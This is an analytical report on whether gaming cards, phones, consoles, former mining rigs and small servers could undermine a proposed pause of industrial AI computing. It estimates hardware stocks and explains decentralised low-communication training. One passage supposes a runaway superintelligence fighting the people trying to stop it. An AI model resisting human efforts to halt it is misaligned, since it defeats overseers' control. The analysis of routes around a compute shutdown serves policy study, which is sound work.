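# Would consumer and idle hardware undermine a pause limited to industrial computing?

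## The proposal to pause industrial computing and the objection to it

An industrial pause is a proposed emergency measure to slow the development of artificial intelligence. Governments or international bodies would switch off most of the world's industrial-scale AI hardware for a year or two and leave personal computers running. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out a version of it in January 2025. Critics of such measures reply that people could keep training AI systems during the pause by pooling gaming graphics cards, old cryptocurrency-mining machines and idle servers over the internet. Whether they could depends partly on engineering and partly on how much of this hardware exists.

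### Chips, operations and data centres

A language model consists of a long list of numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it text cut into short pieces called tokens and gradually adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition on many numbers at once, which suits graphics processors, or GPUs. Manufacturers first built GPUs for video games, and the gaming card in a home computer still belongs to the same family as the chips in an AI data centre. The main differences are that a data-centre chip has more memory, reads it faster, and has much faster links to other chips.

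A single multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). The training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP its developer spends on training it. For ordinary language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Analysts usually measure hardware against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). They convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its total speed by that figure. One H100 at full speed would need about 190 years to train this model. Ten thousand of them, running at a more realistic 40 per cent of their peak speed, would need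 about 17 days.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to 2024. Chips improved far more slowly, so developers had to use many more of them and run them for longer.

They put those chips side by side because the chips exchange results so often. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes them working through a batch of data, computing a small improvement to the model and sharing it with one another, several times a second. Every connection between them adds delay, and over long distances the speed of light becomes a constraint, since light travels through glass fibre at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The public internet also has much less bandwidth. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that works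 on training over the internet, puts it at a hundredth to a thousandth of what chips have inside a data centre.

The result is a small number of enormous buildings. In 2025 xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had 350 megawatts of power and OpenAI's site at Abilene had 240. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports plans to expand them to 1.5 and 1.2 gigawatts, in the range of the world's largest aluminium smelters. No one can hide a building that size for long, and only a few companies can pay for one. Proposals to govern AI through its hardware, including Buterin's, rely on both facts.

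### Buterin's pause button

The proposal to pause industrial computing grew out of a criticism of d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), Buterin's programme to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and computer security, without giving more power to a central authority. People who work on AI safety answered that this would be fine with half a century to spare, but that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling argument against the programme and asked what regulation would make sense if the argument were right.

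Buterin first proposed legal liability, preferably for users of AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted a more "muscular" option, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical period. Windows Central reported the idea as a "global soft pause button". Buterin thought a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

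In the simple version of the proposal, owners would register their AI hardware and authorities would verify its location. In the more advanced version, manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives all three required signatures once a week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so nobody could keep a favoured data centre running without keeping all the others running too. Buterin also suggests optionally requiring cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

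The post does not mention some consequences of this design. Because the machines stop by default, a pause needs no raid or court order. If one signatory declines to sign, the hardware stops within about a week. But the component is installed at the factory, so chips that data centres already own would lack it, and only registration and inspection would cover them until their owners replaced them. For the first years of such a scheme, the hardware that the switch could not stop would therefore include a lot of industrial equipment as well as everyone's laptops.

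Buterin deliberately left consumers out. He rejects "spy chips or kill switches" in consumer laptops as dystopian, and is equally unwilling to force draconian measures on small countries. He can accept these limits because he settles for a cut of 90 to 99 per cent, and only the last few per cent would require controlling computers in people's homes. The weekly signature also helps keep consumers exempt. A company with a data centre can tolerate a machine that must go online once a week for permission to run, but millions of laptop owners would not, and Buterin counts on their annoyance to create "strong pressure" against any later attempt to extend the scheme to them.

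The post gives other reasons for preferring hardware. Having the button would burden developers little until somebody used it. Inspectors could verify the scheme through random checks. Exemptions for armed forces would be hard to arrange, which matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Regulating computing power also seemed more robust than regulating models by their training cost. California's bill SB 1047, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train, already looked dated to Buterin by January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

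The cut in computing has two purposes, and leakage (AI development that continues on hardware outside the pause) affects them differently. The first is to gain time for defences, which fails if people keep building better systems elsewhere. The second is to deprive a dangerous system that already exists of computing power. Buterin argues that a ten- to hundredfold reduction could decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins or loses a fast-moving fight against the people trying to stop it. This second purpose depends on how many machines such a system could still find to run on, even if nobody trains anything new.

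Buterin concedes that liability and the pause button both "have holes in them" and are "only temporary stopgaps", since a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what takes a supercomputer today. Showing that some work would continue during a pause therefore does not refute his proposal. A critic has to show that the continuing work would be large enough, or good enough, to undermine the extra year or two that the pause is supposed to provide.

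One early critic objected instead that the plan was naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that the task is daunting but less so than other kinds of pause, because enforcement is built into the hardware. He argued that the critical decisions come before the dangerous period, and that a defector would need months of preparation to manufacture new hardware, whereas under an ordinary agreement it could flip some switches in secret. This is a good reply for hardware the scheme covers, but it does not address a defector who can make do with exempt hardware, which already exists.

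### The moratorium debate

On 16 December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a cruder alternative, a national moratorium on building data centres. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). Buterin replied on X the next day with points for and against. His first point in favour was "slowdown gud" (quoted in *Vitalik*, energys@Brenda, 2026). Against the moratorium, he argued that it would be more useful to have a pause button, the capability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years, and to hold it back for a more critical moment. He also liked the prospect of a public discussion that separates "super-large clusters" from consumer-grade AI hardware, according to the summary of his post in *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (ChainCatcher,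 2025).

A ban on construction stops growth in computing but keeps every existing chip running, whereas a pause button allows growth until an emergency and then turns nearly everything off.

By early 2026 Buterin had become more favourable to the cruder option of limiting the supply of industrial-grade hardware. In a post that Coinlive summarised, Buterin was open to "anti-data-center populism" and described such limits as a practical and non-dystopian way to delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). Keeping data centres out of densely populated areas would not be enough to change the timeline. Buterin thought a tenfold to hundredfold reduction was feasible in a "static world model", and that the reduction could reach 100 to 10,000 times compared with a future in which chip design keeps advancing. The larger range should be read with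 care because it counts improvements that would never happen. If chip-makers went on improving gaming cards while the supply of industrial hardware stood still, the share of the world's computing power outside the limits would grow every year.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the call into a bill on 25 March 2026, which Sanders's Senate office announced in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that by December 2026 Sanders was asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and cited a Gallup finding that 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area. Opposition to a nearby data centre is a poor guide to how the same people would view rules about their own computers. In a discussion of pausing AI on the blog Astral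 Codex Ten, one reader would accept chip rules only for hardware too powerful to run at home, and called restrictions on anything that works from a normal 120-volt outlet "much too dystopian". This single comment doesn't measure public opinion, but it is roughly the resistance that Buterin anticipates with his exemption.

### The case that the work would move elsewhere

The objection rests on a change in training methods. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) state it most carefully in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They distinguish two things that people often confuse: distributed training, in which one company links several of its own data centres, and decentralised training, in which many parties contribute machines over the internet without a central coordinator. Both use an advance called low-communication training, in which each group of machines works independently on its own copy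 of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. According to the paper, this reduces synchronisation by as much as a factor of 500, which makes it feasible at typical internet speeds. Startups had already used such methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents.

The threat to a pause is that these networks could become truly peer-to-peer, with no central server. New machines would join without anyone's approval, other machines would check their work cryptographically, and when one GPU dropped out the rest would reorganise and continue. Kryś and colleagues describe how this would affect "shutdownability", the option of halting the training or use of a dangerous model. That option exists today because large models need specialised chips in a few known places, but a peer-to-peer network would have no obvious point at which anyone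 could intervene. No training system was fully decentralised when they wrote, though the builders of these systems state this as their goal.

Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, had raised a related worry in the autumn of 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Ball's target was regulation that applies above a fixed amount of training compute, such as the 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's executive order on AI. If a rule obliges data centres to identify any customer who rents enough computing power for a large model, anyone who reads it can see how to avoid it, by splitting the training run into pieces small enough that no single facility has to ask. Three or four pieces might be enough, or it might take millions. Ball also warned more broadly of a "War on Drugs" dynamic, in which officials who try to control AI drive much of its development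 into secrecy and end up with less control than they started with.

Ball's argument applies only partly to an emergency pause, which was not its subject. Splitting a run among four commercial data centres would achieve nothing if all four were off. But the argument does apply to university clusters, small server rooms and idle mining machines, which are far more powerful than a laptop and may still fall below whatever size requires an owner to register. Kryś and colleagues had both this hardware and gaming cards in mind when they called for an estimate of how much computing power people could pool.

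Some of the firmest believers in training AI on volunteers' computers have a commercial interest in it. Pluralis says there is "no core technical blocker" to this kind of training and that certain configurations already work. Gensyn, another company, takes its inspiration from SETI@home and Folding@home, in which people lent spare computer time to the search for extraterrestrial signals and to protein research. Those projects show that people will volunteer machines in very large numbers. But they gave each computer jobs it could finish alone, whereas computers training a single model must keep combining their results.

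A popular version of the objection comes from another Astral Codex Ten reader, who imagined an update to the Chinese app WeChat that reserves 2 per cent of the battery on 1.5 billion phones for AI training, "while technically not being a datacenter". A rough calculation suggests that even this many phones would supply relatively little computing. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so 2 per cent of it is 0.3 watt-hours. If every phone gave that much once a day, the network would run on an average of about 19 megawatts, roughly a twentieth of the power of the Colossus site in 2025, before any loss from slow connections.

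The objection does not depend on phones, though, and its strongest version is roughly as follows. A pause raises the reward for evasion, because whoever can still train has no competitors. The methods are public, and the machines are already in people's homes and offices. A peer-to-peer run has no operator to arrest and no facility to shut down. Governments must then either tolerate such runs, which defeats the purpose of the pause, or police personal computers, which the exemption was meant to prevent. The dilemma is real if a peer-to-peer run could produce something that matters within a year or two.

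### Reasons for doubt

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that communication delays make it almost impossible to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on a network of ordinary computers. He expected the problem to worsen as models grow, because more data has to move between the chips. Ball called the Folding@home scenario unlikely even while warning about it. He listed several unknowns, including whether training would work across different types of hardware, which a pool of home machines would contain.

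Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the same publication that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that can deliver enough computing power for frontier models, even across several sites, so governments have few companies to watch. Anyone who secretly built many small data centres would still need huge amounts of money, scarce chips and conspicuous fibre-optic construction. This argument is persuasive about companies, but it applies less to hardware that millions of people bought years ago for other purposes, which nobody would have to build or hide.

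Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that low-communication training changes how people can use computing power but does not reduce the amount they need. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any trick that volunteers invent. That argument is strong in normal times, but it mostly does not apply during a pause, when the companies' machines are off and the frontier has stopped advancing. A volunteer pool that could never overtake the leading laboratories while they were training new models might still reach the level at which they stopped.

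The doubters also made an exception for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and its developer adjusts it according to the results. RL requires chips to exchange fewer updates than the first stage of training does, so it is easier to spread over slow connections. Erdil stressed how uncertain this was: "We don't know about this new paradigm of RL". The interviews, and the judgement about ordinary computers, date from no later than March 2025. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* considered training on volunteers' computers separately from training across giant companies' linked data centres.

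### What would count as undermining the pause

Much of the disagreement comes from people judging the plan by different kinds of failure. There are at least three, and a pool of home computers could cause one kind but not another.

The plan tolerates 1 to 10 per cent of computing power remaining available for AI. Let I be the industrial computing power that the pause switches off, and U the computing power outside it that people could actually use for AI. After a complete industrial shutdown, the remaining share is U / (I + U). To keep that share at or below 10 per cent, U must be no more than one-ninth of I. For 1 per cent, the limit is one ninety-ninth. If industry had 10 million H100-equivalents, the limits would be about 1.1 million and 101,000. The result depends heavily on what U includes. All existing gaming cards together could do far less useful work than their summed peak speed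 suggests, and any industrial chips that escape the shutdown count towards the same limit.

Whether a pool could match the pre-pause frontier before the pause ends depends on its speed and the time available. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 3.2 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s, the output of some 3,200 H100s at full peak speed. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs ten times that, and a two-year pause halves both figures. Better algorithms would reduce the speed needed, because they achieve the same ability with fewer operations. A pool that catches up in the twenty-third month of a two-year pause has done the pause little harm, and it has only reproduced what the laboratories could do before the shutdown.

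AI could still advance without a large training run, because people would keep their copies of existing models after the data centres shut down. They could refine these models, try out new methods at small scale, or build better software around them. Kryś and colleagues think the later stages of training are particularly well suited to scattered machines, and these stages can add a good deal of ability to a finished model. Some of this work needs only one good computer and a skilled person to use it. A pause could therefore prevent large training runs without stopping this work, which the slower connections and smaller memories of home machines would hinder much less than they would a large run.

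## How much computing power sits in consumer and idle hardware

Nobody keeps a register of the world's graphics cards. Chipmakers publish their revenue every quarter but seldom say how many chips they sold, and no one reports when old cards stop working. Estimates of the industrial chips that a pause would stop, and of the consumer chips that it would spare, therefore infer the number of chips from revenue. They measure raw stock, which is the combined peak speed of every device and so an upper limit on the computing power anyone could use.

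### All graphics processors in 2023

The broadest inventory is AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). It puts all GPUs, plus the AI chips that Google designs for itself (TPUs), at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. The calculation multiplies three numbers for each past year and then adds up the years:

dollars spent on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × share of that year's GPUs still working

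The spending figures come from consulting firms' reports on the GPU market, and the speed per dollar comes from a trend fitted to a dataset of GPUs. AI Impacts assumed that GPUs last six years on average. For the low estimate it assumed three years, which is typical of data centres, and for the high estimate it assumed that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. TPUs add less than 1 per cent to the total.

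AI Impacts calls its lifespan figures "highly speculative". The scope of the market reports is also uncertain because they are paywalled, though they probably include the modest graphics circuits built into ordinary processors. As a check, AI Impacts calculated that Google's PaLM language model used about 0.01 per cent of its estimated total during 64 days of training, which it found plausible. But a total ten times larger or smaller would also have looked plausible.

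The main problem with using this figure in the argument about a pause is that it combines gaming cards with data-centre chips and applies one average speed per dollar to both. Nvidia's A100, the leading data-centre chip of the time, cost at least $10,000 and ran at about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. The RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card that launched at $329, ran at about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which made it about twenty times faster per dollar. The average therefore overstates the speed bought by data-centre spending and understates the speed bought by gamers' spending, and the consumer part of the 4 × 10^21 remains unknown.

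### Data-centre chips since 2022

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, not gaming cards. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it takes the quarterly revenue the company reports from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. This is a much better test than the PaLM comparison, and it suggests that the estimate for industrial computing is more reliable than the one for consumer hardware.

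Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents from peak speed at 8-bit precision. Most of its estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They don't subtract retired chips, but this matters little because chips sold in the last two years make up most of the stock.

The total has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, in data that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Most of the difference comes from including one more quarter of sales. Chips take time to install, so only about 16 million were probably running at the end of 2025, or 12 million if installation takes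 six months.

If sales kept growing at their recent pace, the stock of AI chips reached about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total, so all chipmakers together shipped about 4.5 million. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the amount sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or roughly 26 per cent a quarter. At that rate, chipmakers would have sold another 5.7, 7.1 and 9 million in the first three quarters of 2026.

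Sales of Google's chips fit this pace, at 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports 2 million for the third fiscal quarter of 2026 at Broadcom, which supplies the chips. The 42 million figure is still an extrapolation and could easily be off by 10 million either way.

### The share that a shutdown would miss

Setting the two published inventories side by side gives the simplest version of the objection to an industrial pause. Twenty million H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each make 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If the 4 × 10^21 all belonged to consumers, the share left running after a complete industrial shutdown would be

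4 × 10^21 / (4 × 10^21 + 2 × 10^22) ≈ 17 per cent

The shutdown would thus remove 83 per cent of the world's computing power, short of Buterin's target of 90 to 99 per cent.

| Computing power left running (FLOP/s) | Industrial computing power (FLOP/s) | Share left running |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^21 (AI Impacts, low) | 2 × 10^22 | 7% |
| 4.0 × 10^21 (AI Impacts, best guess) | 2 × 10^22 | 17% |
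| 7.8 × 10^21 (AI Impacts, high) | 2 × 10^22 | 28% |

The plan meets its 90 per cent target at the low estimate, even if every gaming card in the world contributed its computing power, but falls well short at the high estimate.

The comparison has two other faults besides the width of that range. First, it sets GPUs from early 2023 against data-centre chips from the end of 2025, and between those dates people bought tens of millions of new gaming cards and threw out old ones. Second, it counts some data-centre GPUs on both sides, though probably too few to change the overall result. Epoch AI lists about 148,000 A100s for the first months of 2022, equivalent to about 47,000 H100s, so even ten such periods would add up to the equivalent of fewer than half a million H100s.

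Precision matters more, because AI Impacts counted operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models mostly with 16-bit and, increasingly, 8-bit numbers. Modern chips have special circuits for multiplying blocks of these shorter numbers, and data-centre chips have far more of them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an RTX 4090, the top gaming card of 2022, is faster than an H100, at about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s against 6.7 × 10^13. At 16-bit precision, the 4090 reaches about 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s and the H100 about 10^15, six times as much. Measured in 32-bit arithmetic, gamers would own most of the world's computing power, but that measure is useless for predicting who could train a model.

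### A current estimate for gaming cards

A better estimate of consumer computing power requires the number of gaming cards now in use and their typical speed at 16-bit precision. Both are uncertain, so the estimate below uses round numbers.

Manufacturers sold between 30 and 50 million separate graphics cards for desktop computers in a typical recent year. If sales are steady, the number in use equals annual sales multiplied by average life. Sales of 40 million a year and the six-year life from the 2023 inventory give 240 million cards in use.

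For speed, the best guide is the monthly hardware survey that Valve runs among players on Steam, its online shop for PC games. Mid-range cards such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060 have long been among the most common, and the fastest cards are a small minority. Going by Nvidia's specifications, these two models reach about 2.5 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Older cards without the special circuits are slower, and the few expensive ones are several times faster. An average of 3.5 × 10^13 seems reasonable, and gives

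240 million × 3.5 × 10^13 ≈ 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s

or 8.4 million H100-equivalents. A pessimist who assumes 150 million cards at 2 × 10^13 gets 3 million, and an optimist with 300 million at 5 × 10^13 gets 15 million. Counting players in place of sales leads to a lower figure within that range. Steam had about 130 million monthly players in 2021, and one average card each would make about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. That leaves out owners who don't use Steam, but it includes players whose computers have no separate card at all.

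If a pause shut down 42 million H100-equivalents of industrial computing, the 8.4 million in consumer hardware would keep running, or 17 per cent of the combined total. The cruder calculation gave the same percentage, but only by coincidence, because changing to 16-bit precision and current cards roughly doubled the consumer estimate while sales growth doubled the industrial one.

With an industrial stock of 42 million H100-equivalents, a 90 per cent cut allows about 4.7 million usable H100-equivalents outside the pause. On this estimate, gaming cards would exceed that only if people got more than 56 per cent of the raw stock working on AI. For a 99 per cent cut, the limit is about 420,000, or 5 per cent of the raw stock. The 90 per cent target thus looks fairly safe from gaming cards, because it would fail only if the losses from slow connections, small memories and owners who don't take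 part were all very small. Whether the 99 per cent target holds depends heavily on how large those losses are.

### Laptops, phones and consoles

Laptops and phones are far more numerous than gaming cards. In *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025), Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues give 5 to 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a phone and up to 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for a laptop, such as one with Apple's M3 Pro chip. They argue that these devices together rival the cloud, because there are billions of them and they are idle for about eight hours a day.

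In theory, phones could match industrial computing. Every billion phones at 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s adds 5 million H100-equivalents, so four billion would have matched the whole industrial stock at the end of 2025. Xue and colleagues consider devices only while they charge, which removes the battery limit that made the WeChat scheme so weak. But running for only eight hours a day cuts a phone's average contribution to a third, and many of the phones in use are cheaper or older than the ones behind that speed.

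Memory is a harder constraint. A phone may have 8 to 12 gigabytes, but Xue and colleagues report that a single app can typically use only about 512 megabytes. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, which covers its value and the running information used to adjust it. Half a gigabyte therefore holds about 32 million parameters, before counting intermediate results, which often take up more room than everything else. A laptop has perhaps 10 gigabytes to spare. A total that counts phones as small H100s is therefore nearly useless for judging whether they could train a large model. The software that Xue and colleagues built to get round the memory limit still relies on a central server to hand out pieces of the training.

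Gaming laptops should be counted with the desktop cards, since they contain slower versions of the same chips. If 100 million of them each run at 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, they add 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Office laptops are much weaker, and the M3 Pro is not representative of them.

Consoles are powerful for their price, and Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5s. At about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s each at 16-bit precision, 80 million would equal 1.6 million H100-equivalents. But their owners can't install a training program unless the manufacturer approves it. Sony has approved something similar before, when it let PlayStation 3 owners lend their consoles to Folding@home. During a pause, a government could prevent a repeat by dealing with Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo, but no such small group of companies controls what software gaming PCs run.

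### Former mining machines

Cryptocurrency mining left behind two kinds of machine, but only the kind built from graphics cards can train a model. Until September 2022, people earned Ethereum's currency by running a repetitive calculation on ordinary graphics cards, often six or more to a machine. Ethereum then switched to a system that needs no mining, and millions of cards lost their main use within a day.

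The network's total speed gives an estimate of how many cards were mining. Shortly before the change, miners together performed about 9 × 10^14 of these calculations per second, and a typical card performed about 5 × 10^7. That implies about 18 million cards, or somewhat fewer because specialised machines did some of the calculations. At 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, the cards would equal roughly half a million H100s.

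That is slightly more than the limit for a 99 per cent cut, so the former mining rigs would be a concern if they were still together and well organised, but much of the fleet has been broken up. Owners sold large numbers of cards to gamers, and those cards are already counted in the 240 million. The youngest mining cards are now more than four years old, and anecdotal evidence collected by AI Impacts suggests that GPUs last about five years under heavy use. The rigs were also built cheaply for work that needs almost no communication, so each card usually has only a low-bandwidth connection to the rest of the machine. Former mining hardware therefore adds little to the count of gaming cards, though the people who still run such rigs have unusual experience of operating many GPUs at once.

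Bitcoin mining chips can compute only one function, SHA-256. They cannot multiply the arrays of numbers that make up a model, and no software update will change that. Bitcoin miners therefore add nothing to the raw stock of computing power available for AI, though people sometimes count them as spare capacity because they use an enormous amount of electricity.

Bitcoin companies do have sites with power and cooling. Lake Mariner in New York State, which TeraWulf developed for Bitcoin mining, is now on Epoch AI's list of data centres, with about 110,000 H100-equivalents by the end of May 2026 and Anthropic among its users. That computing power comes from new AI chips, which the industrial count already includes. Under the pause, a converted mine would have to shut down with the other data centres.

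### Small institutional servers

University clusters, hospital server rooms and the eight-GPU machines of small companies contain data-centre chips, which are much more useful for training than anything in a home. The industrial total already includes these chips, since sales figures include a chip wherever it ends up. Their importance for a pause depends on how many of them its rules would not cover.

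Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, is an upper limit on the share in small server rooms. It also includes Chinese internet companies, specialist cloud firms and xAI, whose sites are clearly industrial. The share in small server rooms must therefore be much lower, but no public count of it exists.

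Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. The sites that Epoch AI had identified held 5.2 million operational H100-equivalents in March 2026, about 26 per cent of the world total. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reported a similar share, 27 per cent, for more than 60 sites in July. The remaining sites are not necessarily small or hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and a government could demand records that a research group cannot. But a pause that covered only the identified sites would leave most industrial chips running, and those chips would have several times the computing power of all gaming cards combined.

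A smaller gap would still matter. If the authorities missed one AI chip in twenty, 5 per cent of industrial computing power would remain, or about 2 million H100-equivalents in the autumn of 2026. That alone would rule out a 99 per cent cut and make up half of what a 90 per cent cut would leave. The missed chips would have only about a quarter of the gaming cards' raw speed, but they would be far better suited to AI work.

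The Epoch AI figures leave out chips from before 2022, and institutions tend to keep old equipment. A100 sales were small in early 2022, which suggests that the missing chips add up to a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents at most.

### How the stock would change

Under normal conditions the consumer share should shrink, because the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Recent growth is a little slower. The amount added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and total computing power grew 2.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Part of the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin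 chips by July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Gaming cards improve too, but owners replace only about a sixth of them each year. If their raw stock grows by 20 per cent a year, it will reach about 10 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2027. The industrial stock would be about 108 million by then if it kept growing at its current pace. A pause at that point would leave 8.5 per cent of the combined stock running, so the plan would meet its 90 per cent target even if people used every gaming card perfectly. A later pause would therefore leave a smaller share of computing power running, but people would have a greater absolute amount at home, and that amount determines how large a model they could train.

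Even 20 per cent may be too high at present, because data centres have been outbidding consumers for memory chips. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that the market research firm IDC expected shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 per cent in 2026 and to fall again in 2027. IDC estimated that about half of memory capacity was committed to AI. Graphics cards also need memory, so the shortage probably slows their replacement, though people who cannot afford a new card keep the old one for longer.

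A pause would reverse this pressure. Data centres would stop buying, memory would become cheap, and the companies that make AI chips would suddenly lose most of their income. According to Epoch AI, data-centre products have brought in more than 80 per cent of Nvidia's revenue since 2024. Critics of a consumer exemption can argue that Nvidia would then put its best chips into products it could market as gaming cards, and that the exempt stock would grow just when it had to stay small for the pause to work.

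Nvidia has done something similar before. When the United States restricted exports of its fastest chips to China, the company designed weaker versions that complied with the rules. American officials banned one of these, the H800, in October 2023. The next, the H20, began shipping in February 2024, four months later, which is a short time compared with a pause of one or two years. Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, according to analysts cited by Epoch AI.

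Nvidia shipped AI chips equivalent to 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. A year's production at that rate would be almost 12 million H100-equivalents, more than the estimated raw computing power of all gaming cards in use. If a third of that production reached the market as exempt cards, it would add 4 million H100-equivalents, most of what a 90 per cent cut allows. These cards would be new, fast and possibly well supplied with memory.

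There are limits to how far this could go. Gamers would not pay $30,000 for a card, so the buyers would mostly be people who wanted to do AI work, and they would have to buy in bulk to achieve much. The exemption can also be based on a chip's speed, memory and connections rather than its name. This is easier to enforce than any rule about cards people already own, because only a handful of companies design fast graphics chips and even fewer can manufacture them. An authority could cap the performance of new consumer cards at the factory without touching the computers in people's homes.

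## Experiments on training with slow connections and little memory

The world's gaming cards have a combined theoretical speed equal to about 8.4 million H100s, but much of that speed is lost when they train one model together. A card sits idle while it waits for data from other machines, and a card with too little memory cannot hold a large model. Experiments on both problems show how much of the lost speed better methods can recover. In most of these experiments, the slow connection was simulated or assumed.

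### A full copy on every node

The simplest way to split training across machines is data parallelism. Each node (one machine, or several in the same place) holds a full copy of the model and uses its own batch of text to calculate how each parameter should change. These changes make up the gradient, which has one number per parameter. The nodes average their gradients, apply the same change to every copy, and repeat with the next batch. Because the copies stay identical, the result is the same as training on one much larger machine.

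Over a home connection, almost all of the time goes on sending gradients. Epoch AI worked this out for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, assuming that each node uploads at 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a typical speed for a household. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million:

updates: 14.8 trillion ÷ 63 million ≈ 235,000

time per update: 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbit/s ≈ 8.3 days

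total: 235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 5,300 years

Epoch AI rounds this to 5,000 years. The calculation includes a factor of 2 because the nodes first collect the gradients and then distribute the average. Recruiting more volunteers would not shorten the wait, since every node must still send a full gradient for every update, and faster cards would only spend more time idle. If each exchange could take at most ten minutes, the largest model the nodes could train this way would have about 600 million parameters.

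### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the version on which most later work builds. One round goes as follows:

1. Every node starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains alone on its own text for H steps, typically 500.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference sums up everything it learned during those steps.
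4. The nodes average these differences and use the average to update the shared copy. The update also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which worked much better than plain averaging.
5. Every node takes the new shared copy and starts again.

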